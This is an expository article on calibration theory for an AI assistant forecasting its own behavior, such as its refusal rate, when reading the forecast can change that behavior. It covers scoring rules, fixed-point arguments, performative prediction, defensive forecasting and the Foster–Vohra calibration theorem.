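# Calibrated self-prediction when an AI's forecast of its own behavior influences that behavior

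## What a calibrated forecast of one's own behavior is

A self-forecast is a probability that an agent gives for its own future behavior. For example, a person might give a 70% chance that they will go for a run tomorrow, and an AI system might give a 70% chance that it will complete a programming task. A common standard for probability forecasts is calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. A weather forecast does not affect whether it rains, but making a self-forecast may change what the agent does.

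Suppose a company runs an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant answers some requests about dangerous chemicals and refuses others. Before the assistant handles a request, the company shows it the request and asks for the probability that it will refuse.

Developers have practical uses for such numbers. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that where failure has serious consequences, an agent has to know when not to act, so it needs to estimate its chance of success before the attempt. A forecast can also help decide who handles a task. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), a model chooses whether to solve a problem or delegate it before writing any solution, and Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, proposes that people review the requests on which a model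 is unsure whether it will refuse. Reliable forecasts would also fill some of the gaps in testing. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, note that behavioral tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long interactions involving tools and several parties are expensive to stage.

### Calibration and the scores that measure it

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave a definition of calibration that is still in use. Of the events to which a forecaster assigns a 30 percent probability, 30 percent should occur in the long run. Suppose the company has collected 100 forecasts in which the assistant stated only three different probabilities.

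| Forecast of refusal | Requests | Refusals | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The forecasts of 0.1 matched how often the assistant refused. When it forecast 0.5 it refused 70% of the time, and when it forecast 0.9 it refused every time, so it seems to underestimate its tendency to refuse. But groups of 20 are too small to provide strong evidence. An assistant with a true refusal probability of 0.9 would refuse all 20 times in about 12% of such samples.

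The calibration score, K, is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency observed when the forecaster gave it, weighted by how often the forecaster gave it:

K = Σ [n(p)/n] × [a(p) − p]²

Here n is the total number of forecasts, n(p) is the number of times the forecaster said p, and a(p) is the frequency of the event on those occasions. For the table, K = 0.6 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.010. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) counts a forecaster as well calibrated if K goes to zero as the number of forecasts grows. It also restricts the forecaster to a fixed, finite list of values, since the definition is meaningless if no forecast ever repeats.

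A language model may well forecast 0.31 only once, so machine-learning researchers sort forecasts into bins, for example ten of equal width, and compare the average forecast with the observed frequency in each bin. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages their absolute values instead of their squares. With each forecast value in the table in its own bin, ECE is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. Overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel, so wide bins can hide errors. Researchers often compute ECE from a model's confidence in whichever answer it picked, so a 0.1 forecast of refusal counts as 0.9 confidence in complying.

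The Brier score measures how close the forecasts came to the individual outcomes, which K and ECE do not. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it to grade weather forecasts without tempting forecasters to report something other than what they believed. If a refusal is recorded as 1 and a compliance as 0, the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. (Brier added up the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every value; most later authors count only one.) The table's Brier score, B, is 0.106.

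B splits exactly into two parts, B = K + R. The second part, the refinement score, is the average variance of the outcomes within each group:

R = Σ [n(p)/n] × a(p) × [1 − a(p)]

For the table, R = 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.096, and K + R = 0.010 + 0.096 = 0.106, which matches B. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) divides forecasting into two jobs, sorting cases into groups and then putting a label on each group. R depends only on the sorting, and K depends on whether the labels are correct. The company can easily correct bad labels afterward by reading every 0.5 as 0.7 and every 0.9 as 1.0, which brings K to zero and lowers B to 0.096, the value of R.

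Calibration is worth much less when the forecasts don't separate the requests the assistant will refuse from those it won't. The assistant refused 40 of the 100 requests. Had it answered 0.4 every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, with K = 0, but the company would have learned nothing about which requests to expect trouble with. With a single group, its Brier score would have been B = R = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, more than double that of the imperfectly calibrated assistant in the table. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, observes that the overall frequency of an event (its base rate) is always a reliable forecast, but few people would call it informative. His version of the split writes R as the uncertainty in the base rate minus resolution, the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate. For the table, R is 0.24 − 0.144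 = 0.096. For the assistant that always says 0.4, resolution is zero, so R stays at 0.24.

A forecaster can also separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly and still be miscalibrated. Foster and Hart give the example of a forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. R is zero, but K is 1/16 because each forecast is off by 25 percentage points.

### How a forecast can reach the behavior

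All of these scores apply to forecasts of rain as well as of refusals, but a self-forecast can also influence its own outcome. The response function f describes this influence. For a given request, f(p) is the probability that the assistant refuses, given that it has forecast p and everything else is the same. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a function of this sort for any forecast that can influence its own outcome, such as a public prediction about the stock market. Economists and sociologists worried about the problem long before language models existed, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the discussion through Merton, Morgenstern and Simon. *The Theory And Practice Of Predicting One's Own Behavior*, a blog post from Beeminder, a company that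 sells commitment contracts, gives the example of someone who is 75% likely to keep up a daily language lesson all year but becomes 90% likely to by saying so.

To learn the response function f, an experimenter has to hold the request fixed and vary the forecast, for instance by editing the number in the assistant's conversation. In the table, refusals climb from 10% to 100% as the forecast rises, but the requests with a forecast of 0.9 were different from those with a forecast of 0.1, so this pattern doesn't show how the forecast itself affects refusals. A good rain forecaster's record has the same shape, even though the forecasts have no effect on the rain.

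A forecast is sealed when it has no route to the behavior. Suppose the company puts its question in one conversation and sends the user's request in another. The instance of the model that acts never sees the number, so f is flat, meaning the chance of refusal is the same whatever the other instance said. Gondil uses this arrangement for refusals. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) also uses it, asking a model about its response to a hypothetical prompt and then running the prompt in a separate context. However, *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) remarks that an agent able to compute a deterministic forecast for itself has no need to observe it. In principle, the acting instance could still work out what the other instance would have said.

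A visible forecast is one that the agent can read before it acts. (The mathematical literature calls it leaked or leaky.) A forecast is visible whenever the question and the request share a conversation, which *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) calls within-session probing, as opposed to cross-session probing. In this case f(p) may vary with p. Suppose that the assistant refuses 40% of the chemical requests when it sees no forecast, but that seeing one makes it lean toward consistency with the forecast, so that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p for every request. The company takes 0.40 from its sealed records and has the assistant state it before each request. The refusal rate falls to 30%. The company corrects the label to 0.30, as one would correct a weather forecaster, and the rate falls again, to 25%. Further corrections approach 0.20, the only self-consistent forecast, where f(p) =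 p. The correction that worked on the table relied on the outcomes staying the same when the labels changed.

Training is the remaining way that forecasting can influence behavior, and it doesn't require the agent to read any particular forecast. Developers can fine-tune a model, continuing its training on a narrower set of examples, so that its forecasts match its recorded behavior. Binder and colleagues call this self-prediction training. Because the same parameters produce both the forecasts and the behavior, adjusting them to improve the forecasts can also change the behavior, which is called behavioral drift. Even if every forecast is sealed from the agent, the forecasts can therefore still describe the model as it was before the training.

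### Four questions about one forecast

The claim that a model "knows what it will do" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The assistant's calibration depends only on how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. K and ECE measure this match, and an assistant that always states its base rate counts as calibrated on both.

Barkan and colleagues measure how well an assistant's forecasts separate the requests it refuses from those it doesn't. They use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen request that was not refused, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.90 for the table and 0.5, the same as random guessing, for the assistant that always forecasts 0.4. AUROC depends only on the order of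 the forecasts, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but make the calibration far worse. The order is enough for a company that only wants to pick out the requests most likely to be refused, but a company deciding how many human reviewers to hire also needs calibrated forecasts.

Privileged access concerns the source of the knowledge. The term comes from the philosophy of mind, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without outside evidence. For AI systems, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require a process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that infers facts about itself from its own output to a patient who correctly reports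 a fever after reading a thermometer, which a nurse could also have done. Similarly, an outsider who had read the company's log of refusals might forecast the next one at least as well as the assistant does. Binder and colleagues therefore test for privileged access by training a second model on the first model's behavior and checking which of the two better predicts the first. As another control, Blandfort and Pawar ask the model the same question about capable AI agents in general. If those answers predict the model's behavior as well as its answers about itself do, the comparison gives no evidence that the model was drawing on anything specific to itself.

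The slope of f measures how much the forecast moves the behavior, and this influence can make the answers to the other three questions misleading. Imagine an assistant that makes up a probability for each request, reads it back, and then refuses with exactly that probability, so that f(p) = p. It is perfectly calibrated in the long run whatever numbers it picks, and its AUROC is also good if it picks a mixture of high and low ones. It also predicts itself better than any outsider who has not seen the forecasts. Yet before it made up each number, there was nothing about its behavior for it to know. An assistant that tends to do the opposite of what it has just read might forecast itself very well when the forecasts are sealed and badly when they are visible. A good score on visible forecasts is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge until someone has compared it with the score on sealed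 ones.

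## When a forecast can equal the behavior it brings about

Suppose an agent reads its own forecast before it acts and always gives the same forecast, p, for a certain kind of request. It can be calibrated on those requests only if the forecast is self-consistent, meaning that f(p) = p, where f(p) is the probability of the behavior after the agent reads the forecast p. Some response functions f have no self-consistent forecast, and others have several. Economists ran into this problem first, with public forecasts of prices and elections.

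### From Morgenstern to the fixed-point theorem

In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast. Morgenstern thought this set social events apart from natural ones in general. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service whose prediction of a clear road leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

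Two replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and distinguished private predictions, which don't influence events, from public predictions, which can. Sealed and visible forecasts differ in much the same way. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, Simon studied election forecasts that draw voters toward the leading or trailing candidate. All three authors concluded that a correct public prediction exists as long as the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the prediction, meaning that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

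When the forecast is a single probability p, the proof uses g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the probability of the behavior exceeds the forecast. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. If f is continuous, so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1. At that p, f(p) = p. On a graph, the curve of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it has to meet the diagonal. When a forecast covers several probabilities, such as the chances that an assistant will refuse, comply or ask a question, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

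This disproves the claim that public forecasts must defeat themselves. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later wrote more cautiously that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Finding a correct prediction is also harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how much the public will believe the forecast, and might never learn it.

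### Three response functions

One way to look for a self-consistent forecast is to repeatedly replace the current forecast with the latest observed frequency, as the company did in the previous section. The table shows this procedure for three agents, ignoring sampling error.

- The mild conformist has f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.
- The strong conformist has f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³), an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle.
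- The contrarian acts only when the forecast is below 0.5, so f(p) = 1 for p < 0.5 and f(p) = 0 otherwise.

| Round | Mild conformist, from 0.9 | Strong conformist, from 0.45 | Strong conformist, from 0.55 | Contrarian, from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1 |
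| 10 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 |

The mild conformist has one self-consistent forecast, p = 0.4, which is the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.5p. The first forecast, 0.9, is 0.5 too high, and each round halves the error.

The strong conformist has three fixed points. Setting f(p) = p and factoring gives (p − 0.5)(p² − p + 0.125) = 0, with solutions at about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. Suppose the act is refusing a request. If the agent always forecasts 0.146, it refuses 14.6% of the time, and if it always forecasts 0.854, it refuses 85.4% of the time. Its calibration score is zero in both cases, so the same response function allows the agent to be perfectly calibrated while refusing either rarely or often.

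The slope of f determines which of these forecasts the procedure can find. If a forecast misses a fixed point by a small amount d, the next forecast misses it by about d times the slope of f at that point. When the slope is between −1 and 1, the error shrinks and the fixed point is called stable. For the strong conformist, the slope is 4.8p(1 − p), which is 0.6 at the two outer fixed points and 1.2 at the middle one. A small deviation from 0.5 therefore grows by about a fifth each round. Even if developers started at exactly 0.5, an estimate of the refusal rate from 100 requests would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, enough to send later forecasts toward 0.15 or 0.85.

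When the slope is negative, the forecasts jump from one side of the fixed point to the other. With f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.1, which leads back to 0.9, and the forecasts alternate forever even though 0.5 is self-consistent. Moving halfway to the observed frequency fixes this, since halfway from 0.9 to 0.1 is 0.5. Smaller steps don't help at the strong conformist's middle fixed point, because the observed frequency is always further from 0.5 than the forecast was.

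The slope also limits how many self-consistent forecasts there can be. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, p − f(p) increases with p, so it can equal zero only once. An agent can have several isolated self-consistent forecasts only if, over some range, its behavior changes more than the forecast does. Palacio-Vera finds a similar contrast in a model of crowds. The crowd settles into a single stable equilibrium when people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If people instead do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, they can make a fully believed prediction come true even when no correct private prediction was possible.

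### When no self-consistent forecast exists

The contrarian's response function jumps at 0.5, so the proof doesn't apply. Any forecast below 0.5 makes the agent act every time, and any forecast of 0.5 or more makes it never act. The forecasts in the table alternate between 0 and 1 and are wrong in every round. (Against an opponent like this, no deterministic forecasting rule can stay calibrated.)

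Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified Covid-19 example. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents the wave and inaction always allows it, so every forecast is wrong. They propose a separate forecast for each reaction, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts can be correct because, once the reaction is fixed, the forecast has no further effect on the number of cases.

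The same approach would work for an assistant if its forecast affected its behavior only through an intermediate step. If the company sends requests with high forecasts to a human reviewer, and the assistant reacts only to the reviewer's presence, it can forecast its refusals with a reviewer and without one. But if the assistant reacts to the number itself, there is no intermediate step to condition on, so it would have to report a refusal rate for every number it might read, which is the whole function f.

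A language model usually samples its words from a probability distribution, so its chance of acting might fall steeply as the forecast passes 0.5 instead of jumping. Suppose it falls in a straight line from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0 at a forecast of 0.51. This function is continuous and has a fixed point at 0.5, but its slope there is −50, so a forecast of 0.499 would make the agent act 55% of the time. The forecast would have to be within about 0.0002 of the fixed point to keep the gap between forecast and behavior below one percentage point, so the fixed point would be of little practical use.

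### Performative prediction

Perdomo and three colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 with a framework called performative prediction. Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's predictions don't change the data. In this framework, each model produces its own distribution of data once people start using it. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces better. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it produces itself.

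Developers often handle changing data by retraining on the data that the last version produced. For a single probability and squared error, this is the procedure in the table, and the stable models are the self-consistent forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a proof that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the feedback is weak enough. In the single-probability case, this means that the absolute value of the slope of f never exceeds some number below 1. The mild conformist meets this condition, but the strong conformist doesn't.

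Stronger feedback makes the search much harder for models with many parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once feedback is even slightly stronger than this threshold, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This holds even for squared error and a linear response.

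A self-consistent forecast is easier to find when there is a single continuous response function. If the agent acts more than 50% of the time after a forecast of 0.5, some self-consistent forecast lies above 0.5, and if it acts less often, one lies below. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range locates a self-consistent forecast to within 0.001 after ten rounds, but each round requires enough trials to tell whether the agent acts more or less often than forecast.

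### Calibration without a fixed point

These search methods are designed to find a single correct forecast. In 2025, Perdomo showed that a forecaster can efficiently achieve a form of calibration without finding one, for any response function, even one with jumps. Such jumps are common in practice, and Perdomo gives the example of school counselors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a cutoff.

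Perdomo's standard is performative multicalibration. For a request with features x, the forecaster states p and then observes y, which is 1 if the act happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster also has a collection of tests. Each test c assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of request and forecast, and the forecasts pass if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test, where E is the average over requests, forecasts and outcomes, and ε is the error that the forecaster is willing to accept. If the only test gives every case a weight of 1, the average forecast has to match the overall frequency and nothing more. A test that gives weight 1 to chemistry questions and 0 to everything else requires a match on chemistry questions. Tests can also pick out cases in which the forecast was near 0.3, which is closer to calibration as the previous section defined it.

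The algorithm belongs to a family called defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes it as a way of correcting past mistakes that requires no knowledge of the future. For each new request, the forecaster does the following.

1. For any number p it might state, it computes S(p), a weighted sum of its past errors y − p. An error counts for more if the earlier request and forecast were similar to the current request and to p, as measured by the tests. A positive S(p) means that similar forecasts have tended to be too low.
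2. If S(1) is zero or positive, it forecasts 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, it forecasts 0.
3. In the remaining cases, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Because S is continuous, it equals zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster finds such a point by binary search and states it.

In all three cases, the product (y − p)S(p) is zero or negative whether or not the agent acts. The new error therefore never reinforces the accumulated past errors, and it adds at most its own square to the square of their combined size. After T rounds, the combined error is at most proportional to √T, and the average error to 1/√T. Like the 1954 argument, this one uses the intermediate value theorem, but it applies the theorem to the forecaster's own record. The record changes continuously with p as long as the tests do, even when the agent's behavior jumps. The forecaster also doesn't need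 to know f, which removes the requirement Palacio-Vera objected to.

For future use, Perdomo keeps the forecasting rules from all n rounds. Given a new request, the finished forecaster picks one of the n rules at random and states its forecast. With a finite set C of tests that vary continuously with the forecast, every test error is at most

√(|C|/n) + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |C| is the number of tests. For 100 tests and a million observed requests, this comes to about 0.02 with 95% probability.

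Other guarantees fail once feedback gets strong. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes designed to include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the feedback strength L is below 1, the data needed to target the equilibrium that retraining reaches grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², which equals 100 at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or above, no procedure can guarantee sets that are informative and also include the true outcome with the chosen probability.

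### What randomization can and cannot do

The choice of tests matters because a forecaster facing the contrarian can pass the constant test while being wrong every time. If that is the only test, the algorithm reduces to forecasting whatever happened last. The contrarian then acts after every forecast of 0 and never after a forecast of 1. The average forecast and the frequency of acting are both one half, so the forecaster passes.

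Tests that vary smoothly with the forecast rule this out, because they can give different weights to forecasts of 0 and 1. The forecaster can still pass these tests by randomly stating 0.499 half the time and 0.501 the other half. The contrarian acts after every 0.499 and never after 0.501, so it acts half the time, and a smooth test gives almost the same weight to both numbers. The calibration score treats each value separately, so the forecasts score badly, with K ≈ 0.25. No forecasts can score below 0.25 against this agent, since every forecast value is off by at least 0.5. A bin from 0.45 to 0.55 would hide the problem, but ten equal bins would expose it because they have an edge at 0.5.

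The forecasts are reliable for someone who reads both numbers as "about a half", but a reader who looks at the third decimal place could predict the agent perfectly. So Perdomo's result does not mean that the contrarian can state a number and then act with exactly that frequency.

Perdomo uses a milder example to show why the forecaster has to randomize. The agent acts with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5 and with probability p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast equals the probability it produces, but a forecaster that alternates at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number matches the overall frequency and passes every continuous test to any desired accuracy.

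One drawback of randomizing is that two identical people can receive different predictions just because of a coin flip. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) raises this objection about forecasts that don't affect outcomes. When forecasts do affect outcomes, the two people might also be treated differently as a result.

### Calibrated forecasts can be bad ones

Perdomo uses the same example to show that calibrated predictions are not always desirable. The calibrated forecaster predicts about 0.5 and the agent acts about half the time, so the Brier score is about 0.25, the worst any forecasting rule could get with this agent. A forecaster that always predicts 0 would score 0.01, because the agent would then act only 1% of the time. This forecast is slightly miscalibrated but much more informative. Always predicting 1 works equally well, because the agent then acts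 99% of the time.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a forecaster can reduce error. It can learn, by fitting its forecasts to existing behavior, or steer, by making the behavior easier to predict. Calibration tests only compare forecasts with the behavior they produced, so they can't show whether other forecasts would have led to more predictable behavior. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, draws the same point from the work of Oesterheld and colleagues, in which most response functions have fixed points but forecasts at those points can still score arbitrarily badly.

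### Choosing among several fixed points

Accuracy doesn't determine which fixed point to choose for the strong conformist either. The Brier score is 0.125 at both 0.146 and 0.854, compared with 0.25 at the middle fixed point, so it rules out only the middle one. The two outer points are also equally stable. If developers keep re-forecasting, the assistant will end up refusing rarely if the first forecast is below 0.5 and often if it is above 0.5. Developers who picked the first number casually would be setting the assistant's refusal policy without realizing it.

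The developers couldn't learn this from the assistant's later record. At either outer fixed point, the forecast matches the refusal rate, and retraining on the data doesn't change the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. To discover the other fixed point, the developers would have to show the assistant forecasts they expect to be wrong and see how it responds.

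*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and if the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct. The paper contrasts these with models that predict readmission to hospital, where a high predicted risk can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital and makes the forecast wrong.

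Someone therefore has to choose between self-consistent forecasts on grounds other than accuracy. A forecaster that is rewarded for its forecasts may choose the one that earns the most reward. A company choosing for its assistant would need to consider which refusal rate better serves its users and the public, which may well differ between questions about school chemistry and questions about nerve agents.

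## Calibration against an adversary: from Dawid to Foster and Vohra

A response function describes an agent whose tendencies stay the same. A real assistant may change from week to week as developers update it and users bring new requests, and it may react to its earlier forecasts as well as the current one. Mathematicians have asked what a forecaster can guarantee without assuming anything about the events it forecasts. They model this as a game against an adversary who picks the outcomes to make the forecasts miscalibrated. An assistant probably has no such motive, but a guarantee that holds against an adversary also holds for any other pattern of behavior. The game grew out of a puzzle about forecasters who are certain of their own calibration.

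### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

The main result of Dawid's 1982 paper is a theorem about coherent forecasters. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability. Otherwise, someone could offer them a set of bets that they consider fair but that together guarantee they lose money. Dawid imagines a weather forecaster with a coherent probability distribution Π over everything they might ever observe. Each day, they forecast the probability of rain the next day as its probability under Π, given everything they have seen so far.

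To check the forecasts, someone picks a set of test days. They can use any rule they like, as long as the decision to include a day depends only on information available when the forecast was made. Among the test days up to day k, let π_k be the average forecast and p_k the fraction on which it rained. Dawid proved that if the number of test days grows without limit, then

p_k − π_k → 0 with probability one under Π.

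If the test days are those with a forecast close to 0.3, for example, it will rain on close to 30% of them in the long run. The proof relies on the fact that the forecaster, given everything that has happened so far, expects the next error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast) to be zero on average. Such errors cancel out over time, like the winnings from a long series of fair bets, even if the weather on one day strongly depends on the weather on another.

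The probability in the theorem is the forecaster's own, so the theorem doesn't imply that the forecasts will match the weather. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone can coherently be sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. That person is also certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days.

Dawid found this certainty troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster states a temperature that they think the next day's maximum in Denver has an even chance of exceeding. Under Π, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the probability that the maximum exceeds the stated temperature on 80 of the first 100 days is less than one in a billion. If that happens, a coherent forecaster still has to treat the next day as a fair coin toss, because they have already taken the whole record into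 account when choosing the next temperature, even though it would seem sensible to start stating higher ones. Dawid concluded that forecasters who recalibrate in response to feedback are incoherent.

The result also conflicts with what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, the principle that people shouldn't assign a probability of zero to anything that could happen. Miscalibration is common, yet every coherent forecaster has to assign a probability of zero to their own long-run miscalibration. Dawid wrote that this shook his confidence that the theory of coherence applies universally. He recommended that forecasters treat their own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical system, which people modify or discard once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. By the same reasoning, developers shouldn't trust an assistant's forecasts just because the assistant is certain of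 them.

Kadane thought the certainty was reasonable, because the theorem is about the infinitely distant future and no finite run of bad forecasts can contradict a claim about a limit. He added that nobody could write down Π, since it would have to include a response to every possible future discovery in meteorology. Philosophers have continued the debate, and *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* takes up Dawid's question of whether Bayesian forecasters can rationally be certain that they are calibrated.

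### No deterministic rule is calibrated on every sequence

Dawid saw that forecasters could justifiably be certain of their own calibration if they used a coherent distribution that was calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. He doubted that such a distribution existed but did not rule it out.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no coherent forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Suppose the true chance of rain is f(x) whenever the forecaster says x, and f has no fixed point. On the days with a forecast of x, it then rains a fraction f(x) of the time in the long run, which never equals x. This f is like the response function of an agent with no self-consistent forecast, with the weather in place of the agent.

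An even simpler sequence defeats any deterministic forecasting rule, whether or not the forecaster is coherent. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes it in a footnote. It rains on exactly those days when the forecast is below 0.5, so the weather behaves like the contrarian from the previous section. Every forecast value is off by at least 0.5, so the calibration score K stays at or above 1/4 no matter how long the game lasts.

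The contrarian had to read its forecast, but anyone who knows a deterministic rule can work out the whole sequence in advance, because the rule always gives the same forecast for the same history. Dawid discusses a standard Bayesian rule that forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. Its first six forecasts against the contrary sequence, rounded to one decimal place, are as follows.

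| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 0.5 | Dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.3 | Rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | Dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.4 | Rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | Dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | Rain |

The rule would work well for ordinary coin flips, but here its score after six days is 0.33. Sealing the forecast wouldn't help, because the person choosing the weather never looked at it.

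Ji and Gu (2026) credit this negative result jointly to Oakes and to a comment that Dawid published alongside Oakes's paper. Mark Schervish also commented on the paper and suggested how forecasters might get around the result. A sequence designed to make one forecaster miscalibrated may leave another well calibrated, and the more forecasters it has to work against at once, the easier it is for each of them to be well calibrated. A forecaster can use this by picking at random among many rules.

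### The Foster–Vohra theorem

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated against an adversary by randomizing. Their result circulated as a technical report in 1991. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected it without review on the grounds that it "cannot be true". *Biometrika* published it in 1998 as *Asymptotic Calibration*.

Foster and Vohra later stated a slightly weaker version that is easier to prove. There is a randomized forecasting rule F such that, for every ε > 0 and every sequence of outcomes s,

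lim (t → ∞) Pr(K_t(F, s) < ε) > 1 − ε,

where K_t(F, s) is the calibration score after t rounds. The probability comes entirely from the forecaster's own random draws. The adversary may know the rule F, and may choose each outcome after seeing all the earlier forecasts and outcomes. The original theorem guarantees calibration with probability one.

Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995, during a lecture by Foster in Jerusalem. It begins with a finite game of T rounds, in which the forecaster may only state multiples of 1/k from 0 to 1. In each round, the forecaster picks a forecast and the adversary picks an outcome at the same time. At the end, the forecaster pays the adversary the average absolute gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, which is the ECE with each forecast value in its own bin. K is at most this payment, because squaring a gap between 0 and 1 never makes it larger.

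Now suppose the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. The strategy may be random, so the forecaster knows the probability of every outcome but not the outcome itself. Before each round, it computes q, the probability that the event will occur given everything that has happened so far, and states the multiple of 1/k nearest to q. This can go wrong in two ways.

- Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2k), so it adds at most 1/(2k) to the average gap.
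- Chance makes the observed frequencies differ from the probabilities. If the forecaster has used a value n times, the number of events on those occasions typically differs from its expected value by at most √n/2. There are k + 1 possible values and T rounds in total, and the combined effect on the average gap is largest when the forecaster uses every value equally often. It is then at most ½√((k + 1)/T), which is no more than 1/(2k) once T reaches k³ + k².

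The expected average gap is therefore at most 1/k after k³ + k² rounds. For k = 10, that is at most 0.1 after 1,100 rounds.

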